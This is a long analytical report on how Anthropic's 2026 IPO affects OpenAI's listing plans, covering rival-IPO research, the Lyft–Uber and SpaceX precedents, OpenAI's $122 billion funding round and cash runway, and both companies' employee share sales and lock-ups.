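OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and investors, so one company's IPO can affect the other in at least four ways. Friar implied that Anthropic's listing would make little difference to OpenAI's when she told staff that OpenAI was "running our own race." An IPO gives investors a public company to compare the rival with, and it lets the rival read the company's full S-1. It also uses up money that might have bought the rival's shares, and it leaves the newly listed company with more cash, more publicity and shares it can use to buy other companies.

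In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Companies More Likely to Go Public If Their Competitors Do?* (2021), the finance professors Cyrus Aghamolla and Richard Thakor report that private drug developers were significantly more likely to list if a close competitor had recently done so. The effect held after they allowed for market conditions, and it was stronger for firms facing more competition. Firms did not turn to venture capital instead. Aghamolla and Thakor chose drug developers because close competitors can be identified from detailed records of the drugs each private firm is working on.

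OpenAI did roughly the opposite, ruling out a 2026 IPO and seeking about $30 billion from private investors while Anthropic prepared to list. Few drug developers could raise that much privately, so OpenAI had a choice that most firms in the study lacked.

### The rival as a comparable

In an April 2026 note for PitchBook, Rolfes argued that whichever company listed first would define what "good" looks like in the AI industry. He wrote that OpenAI risked "walking into a comparison it did not set on terms it cannot control." He thought Anthropic and the data software company Databricks were closer to being ready.

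The comparison worried him because Anthropic looked like the leaner business. By his count, its infrastructure commitments were about one-twelfth of OpenAI's $1.15 trillion. Its annualized revenue per employee was slightly higher, at about $6 million to OpenAI's $5.6 million. Investors who had learned to judge AI companies by Anthropic's figures might find OpenAI's hard to accept.

The gap between the two companies' commitments has since narrowed. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments before its IPO. The two totals may not cover the same things, but OpenAI's no longer looks twelve times as large. Investors who accepted Anthropic's commitments therefore have less reason to object to OpenAI's.

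The title of Rolfes's note calls OpenAI's offering "the IPO that cannot afford to wait," but he thought mid- to late 2027 was the realistic time for it, because investors would want several more quarters of good results. By his reasoning, OpenAI could not have avoided the disadvantages of waiting just by listing sooner.

Having a similar company already listed helps the second company if investors like the first and see the two as alike. It does harm if the first company's shares fall, or if investors value it for strengths that the second lacks. The comparison also changes with the first company's share price. Anthropic's valuation rose from about 19 times its run rate at the IPO price to about 27 times on 4 December. Applied to OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion, those multiples give valuations of $950 billion and $1.35 trillion, one below and one above the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly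 wanted. OpenAI might not get the same multiple, since its sales had stalled and its losses were much larger. By 2027, investors will compare OpenAI with Anthropic's latest results and share price, not with the November IPO price of $83.

In *Evidence of Information Spillovers in the Production of Investment Banking Services*, Benveniste, Ljungqvist and colleagues (2001) measured how much one IPO affects another by comparing the amount each company first planned to raise with the amount it raised. They used 6,181 completed US IPOs and 1,422 withdrawn ones from 1985 to 2000. Companies raised more than planned when other IPOs in their industry were going well. A one-standard-deviation improvement in those other IPOs' first-day gains, or in how much more they raised than planned, added roughly 3.5 to 5 percentage points to a company's own increase over plan.

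That effect is modest, since other companies' offerings and market conditions explained only about 8% of the variation in these changes. The full model explained 18% of the variation in young industries such as software and pharmaceuticals, and 4% in mature ones. AI is a young industry, so how investors receive Anthropic's IPO probably matters more to OpenAI than a rival's IPO would to a manufacturer. The published version, by Benveniste and colleagues (2003), also concludes that companies consider how other current offerings are doing when they adjust their terms and decide whether to go ahead.

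### What OpenAI can learn from Anthropic's S-1

In June, Rolfes gave Axios a more encouraging view of OpenAI's position. He said that if Anthropic published extensive information while OpenAI was still early in its SEC review, public and regulatory attention might shift to Anthropic. OpenAI could then adjust its own approach based on what Anthropic disclosed.

OpenAI can now see how Anthropic explained its computing contracts, its founders' voting control and the risks of its technology, and which of these drew criticism. The SEC also publishes its staff's comments on an S-1 and the company's replies, but only at least 20 business days after the review ends, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. OpenAI's lawyers can then answer many of the same questions in the company's own filing before the staff ask them.

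The S-1 is also useful to OpenAI as a competitor because it shows what Anthropic spends on computing and how much revenue it loses to price cuts. Anthropic has to rely on leaks for the same facts about OpenAI.

Benveniste and colleagues tested a theory that the first company to list pays for information that later ones get free. Large investors have to spend time and money working out what a new kind of business is worth, and the company rewards them by selling its shares for less than they are likely to fetch on the market. Once the shares trade, everyone can see the price. Anthropic's shares gained 17% on their first day, slightly below the study's average of 20%. That gain comes to about $14 billion across the public offering, only part of which can be payment for information. OpenAI can use what investors learned without having paid for it.

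Going first was also riskier in their sample. Companies that filed after at least 180 days without another filing in their industry were 14.6% less likely to complete their IPOs than companies that filed late in a wave, and early followers were 5.5% less likely. But following was safer only if the other IPOs succeeded. While the average withdrawn IPO was pending, 44% of the other pending IPOs in its industry also failed, compared with 9% for the average completed IPO. If Anthropic had withdrawn in November, OpenAI's 2027 plan would have looked much riskier.

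A rival's disclosures can also create unwelcome pressure to match them. Kim and Ljungqvist (2021), in *Information Externalities Among Listed Firms*, studied 6,308 listed companies after one of their five most similar competitors filed an S-1 between 1996 and 2017. They compared these with similar companies that had no such filing. Of the people who looked up a listed company's SEC filings, 58% also looked up the competitor's S-1 within a month. More analysts began covering the listed company, and its shares became about 3% easier to trade, though only for one quarter.

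The listed companies also started to disclose more, and this change lasted. OpenAI has no public shares, so the trading result does not apply to it yet, but the pressure to disclose probably does. Investors who have read Anthropic's accounts will expect the same figures from OpenAI, which will find it harder to leave out the unflattering ones.

Rolfes's April and June arguments are compatible because OpenAI can change how it presents its business more easily than it can change its results. Anthropic's S-1 can help OpenAI write a clearer prospectus and prepare for difficult questions, but how OpenAI compares will depend largely on its revenue growth and losses, which the S-1 can't improve. OpenAI could benefit from both the comparable and the extra preparation if its 2027 results hold up well against Anthropic's, but otherwise good preparation will make only a small difference.

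### Competition for investors' money

Axios also wrote in June that "investor dollars are finite." A fund that caps its holdings in AI companies, for example, may have to sell some Anthropic shares before it can buy OpenAI's.

Braun and Larrain (2009), in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?*, found evidence of this effect in 254 IPOs in 22 emerging markets. In the month of an IPO, the shares that tended to move most closely with the new company's fell relative to other shares, and the drop was permanent. That is a bad sign for OpenAI, whose shares would probably move more closely with Anthropic's than with almost any other company's. An investor who already owns Anthropic would gain little diversification by adding OpenAI.

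The effect was stronger for large IPOs and in markets less connected to the rest of the world. Anthropic's record size points to a larger effect, but its New York location points to a smaller one because the city draws money from around the world.

Nvidia and Microsoft have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, including in Anthropic's $26 billion private sale. They can't also put the money they spent on Anthropic into OpenAI, although each has business reasons to support both.

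If OpenAI waits, investors will have time to raise more money. If Anthropic's shares keep rising, some holders may also want to sell a few and buy OpenAI to spread their risk. But if Anthropic's lock-up lasts the usual six months or so, insiders will be free to put many more of its shares on the market from around May 2027, just as OpenAI may be preparing its own IPO.

### A richer rival

Anthropic received about $117 billion from its share sales, before fees, on top of the $112.4 billion it held at the end of June. It can spend this on computing, staff and lower prices, all of which could hurt OpenAI.

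It can also buy companies with its shares. At its first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion, a $10 billion acquisition paid for in new shares would dilute existing owners by about 0.6%. OpenAI can do this too. In 2025 it agreed to buy io, a hardware startup co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion, mostly in stock. But a seller who accepts private shares has to trust a valuation that the stock market has not tested, and may have to wait years to sell them.

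Research is mixed on whether an IPO hurts rival companies. *The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) found that listed companies' shares fell when another company in their industry completed an IPO and rose when one withdrew its IPO. Their operating performance also worsened after the completed IPOs. *Identifying An IPO's Impact on Rival Firms* (Spiegel and Tookes, 2016) reports that the 2010 study covered 134 large IPOs and that the industry lost between 0.5% and 1.0% of its market value within days. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the same percentage loss would be between $4 billion and $9 billion, less than its operating loss in a single quarter.

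Spiegel and Tookes questioned whether the IPOs caused the damage. Companies may go public because they expect their industry to get tougher, in which case their rivals would have suffered anyway. To test this, the researchers built a model that forecasts each company's profits and value, assuming that changes in an industry affect all its companies in the same proportion. If going public gave a company an advantage, it should beat its forecast by more than its rivals beat theirs.

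They estimated the model for between 741 and 855 IPOs, depending on the period, and found no such advantage. The test detected artificial increases in the new companies' profitability as small as 1%, so it would probably have caught a real advantage of that size. The industries did become more competitive. A company that stopped spending to attract customers would have lost half of them in about 17 quarters before the median IPO, but in about five afterward. Rivals' values still barely changed in the median industry, because companies also cut what they spent on winning customers.

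The 2016 draft of Spiegel and Tookes's *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?* concluded that IPOs foreshadow changes in an industry but do not cause them. The published version (2020) still attributes most of the changes to industry trends, but it also identifies some "competitive" IPOs that helped the newly public company at its rivals' expense.

Henry (2023), in *The competitive effects of IPOs on industry rivals*, used the Nasdaq's performance after a company filed to separate the effect of an IPO from the reasons for holding one, because a rising market makes a company more likely to complete its IPO, whatever its rivals are doing. He found no average effect on rivals' sales growth, profit margins or valuations after three years. But rivals with little cash or a lot of debt did worse on all three, invested less and hired more slowly. OpenAI's risk therefore depends heavily on whether it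 can keep raising money.

*Does an Industry Effect Exist for Initial Public Offerings?* also reports no significant average effect on rivals' share prices, because good news about the industry and the threat of a stronger competitor cancel out. Rivals tended to gain from the first IPO in an industry after a quiet period, but to lose from technology IPOs and from larger IPOs in competitive industries. Anthropic was one of the first leading AI developers to list, which should help OpenAI, but its IPO was also a very large technology offering in a highly competitive industry.

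### Why a company with enough cash might still list

Friar argued that OpenAI could wait because it had raised $122 billion in March. *IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision* (Chemmanur and He, 2008) gives a reason why having enough cash may not settle whether a company should wait.

They model two private companies, one more productive than the other. Each can list before or after it learns whether the industry's productivity will jump. Listing is costly, but it provides cheaper capital and lets a company take market share from a rival that stays private.

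In the model, if listing didn't win market share, neither company would list early. The stronger one would list only if its productivity jumped and it needed money to expand, and the weaker one would never list. If listing does win market share, both may list early, and a company with all the cash it needs may do so just to protect its customers. The published version (Chemmanur and He, 2011) keeps this two-company setup. Because the model assumes that listing wins market share, it isn't evidence that OpenAI will lose customers by staying private.

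They then tested the model's predictions on 6,647 IPOs. Among companies that listed during a wave, the earliest 25% went on to earn returns on assets 2.3 percentage points higher than the last 25%, a large difference given that the average return was 5%. But the early listers may have been better businesses to begin with, since in the model the more productive company gains more from going first. The difference therefore does not mean that OpenAI could have raised its profits by listing sooner.

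### How far these results apply to trillion-dollar companies

Most of the IPOs in these studies were tiny compared with Anthropic's. The median US company that went public between 1980 and 2015 had annual sales of $47 million and was worth $178 million in 2005 dollars, according to figures that Spiegel and Tookes cite. Anthropic's valuation at its IPO was thousands of times larger.

Some effects probably grow with size, since an IPO that raises more than $80 billion strains investors' budgets more than one that raises $80 million and gives the company more to spend against its rivals. Other effects may be weaker for large companies, which often have more alternatives to the stock market than small ones do. OpenAI raised more privately in March than Anthropic did in its record public offering.

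Most of the research on rivals also concerns companies that were already listed. Their share prices react within days, while OpenAI's valuation changes only when it raises money or arranges a share sale. The studies are therefore more useful for judging when a rival's IPO is harmful than for estimating how much harm Anthropic's might do.

### Lyft and Uber in 2019

The ride-hailing companies Lyft and Uber are a closer match. They competed directly, lost a lot of money, and submitted confidential draft IPO filings to the SEC on the same day in December 2018. Lyft, the smaller company, listed first. Uber reportedly sped up its own plans after learning that Lyft would soon go public, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

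| | Lyft | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Public S-1 | 1 March 2019 | 11 April 2019 |
| First day of trading | 29 March 2019 | 10 May 2019 |
| Amount raised | $2.3 billion | $8.1 billion |
| IPO price | $72 | $45 |
| First-day close | $78.29 (up 9%) | $41.57 (down 8%) |
| End of 2019 | $43.02 (down 40%) | $29.74 (down 34%) |
| End of 2024 | $12.90 (down 82%) | $60.32 (up 34%) |

The percentages compare each price with the IPO price.

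Lyft's shares fell below their offer price on the second day of trading. They were at about $55, 23% below the offer price, by the evening Uber set its own price. Uber chose a price near the bottom of its $44 to $50 range, which valued it at about $82 billion, including potential shares. Banks had suggested as much as $120 billion the previous fall.

Lyft's slump probably contributed to that, but it was not the only cause. The US raised tariffs on Chinese goods on the day Uber began trading, and the stock market had been falling all week. Investors also had doubts about Uber itself, which had an operating loss of about $3 billion in 2018.

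Uber had little time to benefit from going second. It published its S-1 less than two weeks after Lyft's first trade and began trading six weeks after Lyft did. OpenAI will have longer. Even a January listing would come at least six weeks after Anthropic's, and a mid-2027 listing would follow at least two more of Anthropic's quarterly reports.

Listing after Lyft may have lowered the price Uber received in May 2019, but the order did not determine how the two companies did in the long run. Both had lost more than a third of their IPO value by the end of 2019. Uber later became consistently profitable and its shares recovered, while Lyft's kept falling, so Uber's shareholders did far better over the five years after its IPO.

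### SpaceX in June 2026

SpaceX's $75 billion IPO came five months before Anthropic's. Barmann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* that SpaceX was worth more than $1.7 trillion at its IPO and briefly reached $2.1 trillion on the first day. Its shares then fell, and OpenAI's advisers treated the drop as one reason for caution about 2026.

That was an early and unreliable signal. SpaceX recovered and peaked at $2.3 trillion on 6 October, about a third above its IPO value, before becoming volatile again. If OpenAI had judged the market in early October instead of late June, SpaceX would have been an argument for listing soon. SpaceX is also an imperfect comparison because much of its business is in rockets and satellites.

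SpaceX's IPO is a more useful test of whether one huge IPO uses up the money for the next. Anthropic then raised even more, during a much worse period for technology shares, so SpaceX clearly did not exhaust demand for very large IPOs. A third offering might not go as well, since investors now own shares in both companies.

Changes in investor confidence can also matter far more than the amount a single company raises. According to Barmann, Nvidia's market value fell from $5.54 trillion on 9 October to about $3.71 trillion on 17 November. The decline was about 15 times the total of Anthropic's share sales.

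### Whether OpenAI was wise to wait

Two days before Anthropic's debut, Barmann wrote that OpenAI's decision to delay was "seeming wiser by the day." AI shares were falling, data centers had become unpopular with voters, and Anthropic was about to sell shares at one of the worst times of the year for the industry.

He also gave the opposite view, based on an Associated Press article. If the AI boom was about to end, it was better to sell shares immediately, because demand for IPOs can vanish quickly. OpenAI's delay could then be a mistake, especially if it needed to raise cash in 2027.

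In June, shares of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13% on reports that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to go public, Dina reported. But SoftBank's shareholders had been hoping for an early payoff, so their reaction is better evidence of how they saw the wait than of how they saw Anthropic going first.

Anthropic's debut weakened the argument that the market was too poor for an AI listing. Callie Cox, an investment strategist at Plancorp, called the debut "an important barometer for investors' AI appetite" (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). She also warned that popular IPOs rarely do well at first. Anthropic has been an exception so far. By 4 December, its shares were at about $120, which was 45% above the offer price and already above the average target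 of about $116 set by the first five analysts to recommend the stock.

Two weeks is a short test, and the result can't show what investors would have paid for OpenAI, which had less revenue and much larger losses. Those losses were a better reason for OpenAI to wait than market conditions.

The timing of OpenAI's growth suggests instead that waiting to list may have hurt the company. A prospectus with third-quarter results would have shown revenue rising almost 50% in three months, and it would have come out before reports that OpenAI's run rate had stalled. If growth stays slow, the fall of 2026 may have been OpenAI's best chance to sell shares at a high price. But it could have listed then only if its accounts and internal controls were ready, which Friar had reportedly doubted.

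Anthropic's success does not seem to have made raising money easier for OpenAI yet. OpenAI was still struggling to complete its private round in early December, even though Anthropic's shares had risen sharply. OpenAI's investors may have been reacting to the flat sales, the availability of Anthropic's shares, or both, and the reports do not separate the two.

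## What waiting costs OpenAI and its employees

Friar told staff that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility on when to go public, according to The Next Web. That flexibility depended on whether investors had paid the money and how fast OpenAI was spending it.

### Where the $122 billion came from

OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round on 27 February, with all of the money coming from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The round closed on 31 March at $122 billion, including $3 billion from wealthy individuals, according to Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding* (2026). Microsoft and many investment firms also took part. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding*, calls the total "committed capital," meaning investors had promised the money but not necessarily paid it.

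| Investor | Promised | Paid by 19 August |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Unclear |
| Others | $12 billion | Unclear |

Amazon's share looked the least certain. It paid $15 billion in the first quarter, but the other $35 billion was contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Either event would oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares, but it could also buy them at any time "in our sole discretion," according to a filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

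Amazon paid OpenAI $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion in July without waiting for an IPO, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. It did not explain why. The IPO clause cannot have forced the payments, because GeekWire reports that Amazon's deadline would have fallen at least five business days after OpenAI published its S-1, and OpenAI still has not published it. Meeting the milestone, which Amazon's filing does not disclose, would have required Amazon to pay the whole remaining sum within five business days. Its second-quarter payment was only partial, so it looks voluntary.

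Until July, an IPO would have brought OpenAI up to $35 billion from Amazon, in addition to the money raised from public investors. Amazon's obligation would have lapsed at the end of 2028, so waiting too long could have lost OpenAI that funding. By the time Friar spoke in August, OpenAI no longer needed an IPO to secure the money.

SoftBank agreed to pay in three installments of $10 billion, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It borrowed the money for the first two, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). The third was due six weeks after Friar addressed staff. SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) announced that the company would repay the outstanding $25.9 billion of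 its bridge loan on 15 September, which suggests that it could also fund the October installment.

Bloomberg wrote on 1 April that Nvidia and SoftBank "each put in $30 billion," but SoftBank had paid only a third of its share by then, so Nvidia may not have paid in full either. OpenAI had therefore received between $70 billion and $112 billion of the $122 billion by 19 August. Its bank balance was different because it had some cash before the round and had been spending since April.

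About two-thirds of the money came from Amazon and Nvidia, which also sell OpenAI computing power or chips. Alongside Amazon's investment, OpenAI announced that it would use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and it expanded its cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. If spread evenly, that is $12.5 billion a year, enough to return Amazon's $50 billion investment in four years. These commitments leave OpenAI with less freedom over how it spends the money than over when it lists.

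### Why the computing totals differ

Reports of OpenAI's computing bill range from $600 billion to $1.15 trillion.

| Total | Date of the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | February 2026 | Planned computing spending to 2030 |
| $750 billion | July 2026 | Infrastructure budget to 2030 |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | Computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| $1.15 trillion | April 2026 | Full value of deals with suppliers |

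OpenAI presented the $600 billion figure to investors as a moderation of its plans. It then raised its budget by 25%, according to Rochefort (2026) in *OpenAI flambe*. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation, obtained by the Financial Times, that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the figure may include infrastructure that the February target left out, so part of the increase could be a change of definition.

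The largest figure, from Rolfes, is the full value of OpenAI's deals, including payments due after 2030, so it measures something different from the other figures. For example, the $100 billion Amazon expansion runs into 2034. At an even pace, OpenAI would pay only about $60 billion of it by the end of 2030.

Rolfes's headline total also seems to be out of date. His chart lists $350 billion for Broadcom, $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon, $100 billion for Nvidia, $90 billion for AMD and $22.4 billion for CoreWeave. Those add up to $1.25 trillion, $100 billion more than his headline total. The difference matches the Amazon expansion, which OpenAI signed after the November 2025 tally he cites.

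Revenue will pay for much of the computing and partners will finance some of the construction, so these sums are not forecasts of how much cash OpenAI will use up. The July presentation put OpenAI's negative free cash flow, the amount by which spending exceeds the cash coming in, at $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. That was $27 billion less than OpenAI's May projection, even though the computing bill had grown. Stan attributes the difference to partners. A company that rents a data center pays for it over many years, while the owner has to fund construction at the start. In July OpenAI was discussing up to $250 billion of financial support from Nvidia to help it lease a data center in Ohio, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI CFO透露营收增长超预期* (2026).

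### How long the money lasts

The simplest estimate divides the March round by OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter:

$122 billion ÷ $12.3 billion = 9.9 quarters

Starting in April 2026, the money would last until about the end of September 2028. But Jinrongjie (金融界) points out that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. Excluding stock-based pay, which uses no cash, the second-quarter loss was $10.1 billion, and at that rate the money would last 12 quarters. Buying equipment has the opposite effect, because the company pays at once but its accounts spread the cost over several years. Costs are also rising, and at the third quarter's loss of $13.5 billion, the money would last nine quarters.

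Forecasts of cash use are a better guide. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to use $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 80% above the company's earlier forecast, so that forecast must have been around $25 billion. Spending sped up in the second half of the year, so Friar may have had a much lower number in mind in August.

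| Period | Cash used | Left from the $122 billion |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | $34 billion | $88 billion |
| 2027 | $40 billion | $48 billion |
| January to September 2028 | $48 billion | Nothing |

The first row spreads the year's $45 billion evenly over 12 months, which slightly understates spending after March. The last row subtracts $85 billion for the first two years from the $278 billion projected for 2026 to 2030, leaving $193 billion, or about $64 billion a year. This happens to match the simple division, even though projected cash use stays below the recent operating losses until 2028 and then exceeds them. The July projection predates this year's overspending, so the later years could be worse.

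The table assumes investors pay everything they promised. It leaves out the cash OpenAI already had in March and anything it has raised since.

Revenue is the biggest uncertainty. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects sales to triple from $35 billion this year to about $105 billion in 2027. If its run rate started 2027 at $50 billion and rose steadily, it would have to reach $160 billion by December for the year to average $105 billion. If sales instead stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI cut nothing, it would use $95 billion in 2027, and the remaining $88 billion would run out before the end of the year. This is an extreme case, because serving fewer customers costs less and OpenAI would surely cut something. Still, much of the runway depends on growth, which had stalled by the end of November.

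OpenAI's own forecasts support Friar's point about timing. The company could list at any time in 2027 and still have about $50 billion of the March money left. But that money could not pay for its plans to 2030, which are projected to require $278 billion, $156 billion more than the whole round.

### Raising more since August

In September, OpenAI held early talks about a private funding round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. By early November it had raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At this year's pace of spending, $11 billion covers about three months.

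Friar said in November that the round was still open, at a valuation nearly 50% above March's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). The target by then was $20 billion. On 1 December the round was still incomplete, and potential backers were questioning both the valuation and how much more capital OpenAI would need, according to EconoTimes' *Investor Doubts Complicate OpenAI’s $20 Billion Financing Round* (2026).

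Dina, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has given investors more time. It also plans to borrow, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes debt expensive. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improved quickly. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said the companies "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another," presumably meaning that Anthropic deserved the higher valuation.

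Anthropic's fully diluted value was about $1.9 trillion, so the market had already valued it well over 20% above OpenAI. The newspaper's figure of $1.4 trillion, which would be only 12% above OpenAI, appears to leave out potential shares.

A lower price would cost OpenAI's existing shareholders, including its staff, because the company would have to sell a larger stake to raise the missing $156 billion. That stake would be about 12% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about 18% at March's $852 billion.

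### Can OpenAI stay private?

Sam Lessin of the venture capital firm Slow Ventures told CNBC that OpenAI "probably can stay private." The Next Web quotes the remark without any reasoning, but OpenAI's fundraising record in August supported it. The company had just raised more from private investors than any company had ever raised in an IPO.

Rolfes argued in April that OpenAI could not safely wait, partly because a rival might list first and set the terms of comparison. On finances, he argued that OpenAI has fixed obligations but variable revenue. The Oracle contract alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion in net revenue he showed for OpenAI that year.

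The Oracle comparison has held up poorly, since OpenAI now forecasts twice as much revenue for 2027. Rolfes also treats the commitments as firmer than OpenAI's targets suggest. In February, OpenAI planned to spend about half of his total by 2030, so it expected many of the payments to come later or not at all. His general point has held up better, because OpenAI has used 80% more cash than it forecast in a year when its sales stopped growing for at least two months.

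Rolfes and Lessin disagree less than their wording suggests. Rolfes thought mid- to late 2027 was a realistic date for the IPO, and OpenAI can afford to stay private until then. Lessin's view is harder to defend after that. Private investors who hesitate over the last $9 billion of a $20 billion round are unlikely to supply $156 billion, and OpenAI would be asking lenders for large sums without a credit rating. It could stay private permanently only if revenue beat its forecasts or it built much less.

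### How OpenAI's staff sell their shares

The employees Friar addressed had their own money at stake, because OpenAI pays staff partly in equity that they earn over several years. Before the October 2025 restructuring, this equity consisted of "profit participation units," a claim on future profits. Staff now hold ordinary stock, but it isn't traded on an exchange, so they generally need OpenAI to arrange a sale.

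In a tender offer, the company decides who may sell shares at a set price and usually caps how much they can sell. Holders choose how much to offer, receive cash for what the buyer purchases, and keep the rest. OpenAI has run three large tender offers, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Completes $7B Share Buyback in Preparation for Potential IPO*.

| Tender offer | Amount sold | Price or valuation |
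|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.5 billion | $210 a share |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| 2026 | About $7 billion | $687.69 a share, or $852 billion |

In 2024, SoftBank bought shares from roughly 400 current and former employees, who could sell up to $10 million each (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*). The next year, OpenAI raised the cap to $30 million. About 75 of the more than 600 sellers reached it (Particle.news, *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*), so about an eighth of the sellers received a third of the $6.6 billion.

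OpenAI had allowed sales of up to $10.3 billion in that offer, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*. Staff sold less than two-thirds of that amount. The cap may explain some of the shortfall, but many holders probably expected the price to rise later, as it did.

The Decoder reports that Altman announced the 2026 price in his June message to staff. Someone who sold 1,000 shares received $687,690 before tax. At the current round's $1.25 trillion valuation, those shares would be worth about $1 million if OpenAI has not issued many new shares since.

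SentiSense describes the 2026 offer as a buyback, with no new outside investors. If OpenAI paid for the shares itself, the $7 billion came out of the same cash that was supposed to give it flexibility. That amount equals nearly two months of OpenAI's spending at this year's rate.

Tender offers help long-serving staff much more than recent hires while they wait for an IPO. In 2025, employees could sell only shares they had held for at least two years. If OpenAI keeps that rule, anyone who joined in 2026 can't sell in a tender until 2028, but an IPO in 2027 might well let them sell sooner.

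*OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) argues that private companies now use these sales as a form of pay. Smalera wrote it for Augment, a marketplace for private shares, which benefits when people see such sales as normal, but OpenAI's three offers in about two years fit his description. Staff still cannot count on a fourth, because either OpenAI would have to spend its own cash or investors would have to buy the shares, and investors have been slow to fill the current round.

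### What Anthropic's staff could sell

Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, without waiting out a full lock-up (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus, puts the total at up to 315 million shares, held by current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders. At the first day's closing price, those shares were worth $30.6 billion, more than four times OpenAI's entire 2026 tender. It is not known how many the holders sold.

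The other shares become available in stages:

| Date | Additional shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

These later releases also include non-voting shares, so they probably cover outside investors as well as staff. Further releases follow each set of quarterly results, until the last restrictions end about a year after the IPO. Anthropic had considered a longer lock-up than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The resulting lock-up is longer than the standard six months for some shares and much shorter for others. New supply will therefore reach the market throughout the period when OpenAI may be preparing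 to list, instead of arriving all at once in May.

A listing lets staff sell their shares but doesn't guarantee a good price. Anthropic's shares fell to $88.30 on their second day and had risen to about $120 by 4 December, so an employee who sold at the lower price received about a quarter less than they would have by waiting two weeks. By contrast, shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, which hurt employees who held on to them, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

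Selling early can be costly too. Smalera reports that Anthropic completed a tender offer in April at a valuation of $350 billion. Seven months later, the company went public at more than four times that valuation. Anthropic staff who sold in April gave up a far larger gain than OpenAI staff who sold in their company's 2026 offer have so far.

OpenAI has not published lock-up terms. If it listed in June 2027 with a standard six-month lock-up, its staff could first sell on the market in December 2027, 13 months after Anthropic's staff. If it copied Anthropic's allowance for first-day sales, the gap would be seven months.

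### Moves between the two companies

People have been leaving OpenAI for Anthropic since former OpenAI employees founded it. Two prominent researchers, Jan Leike and John Schulman, followed in 2024, long before either company filed for an IPO. Schulman left Anthropic within months.

The coverage of this year's executive departures from OpenAI does not tie any of them to the order of listing.

The order of the IPOs could still affect recruitment. Rolfes counted about 4,500 employees at OpenAI in April, with plans to nearly double that by the end of the year, and about 5,000 at Anthropic. OpenAI therefore has to persuade thousands of people to accept shares whose value they cannot look up, while Anthropic can offer shares with a daily price. Some candidates may prefer OpenAI's shares if they think those have more room to rise because the company has not yet listed. Anthropic had been public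 for only 15 days by 4 December, too short a time for any effect on hiring to show.
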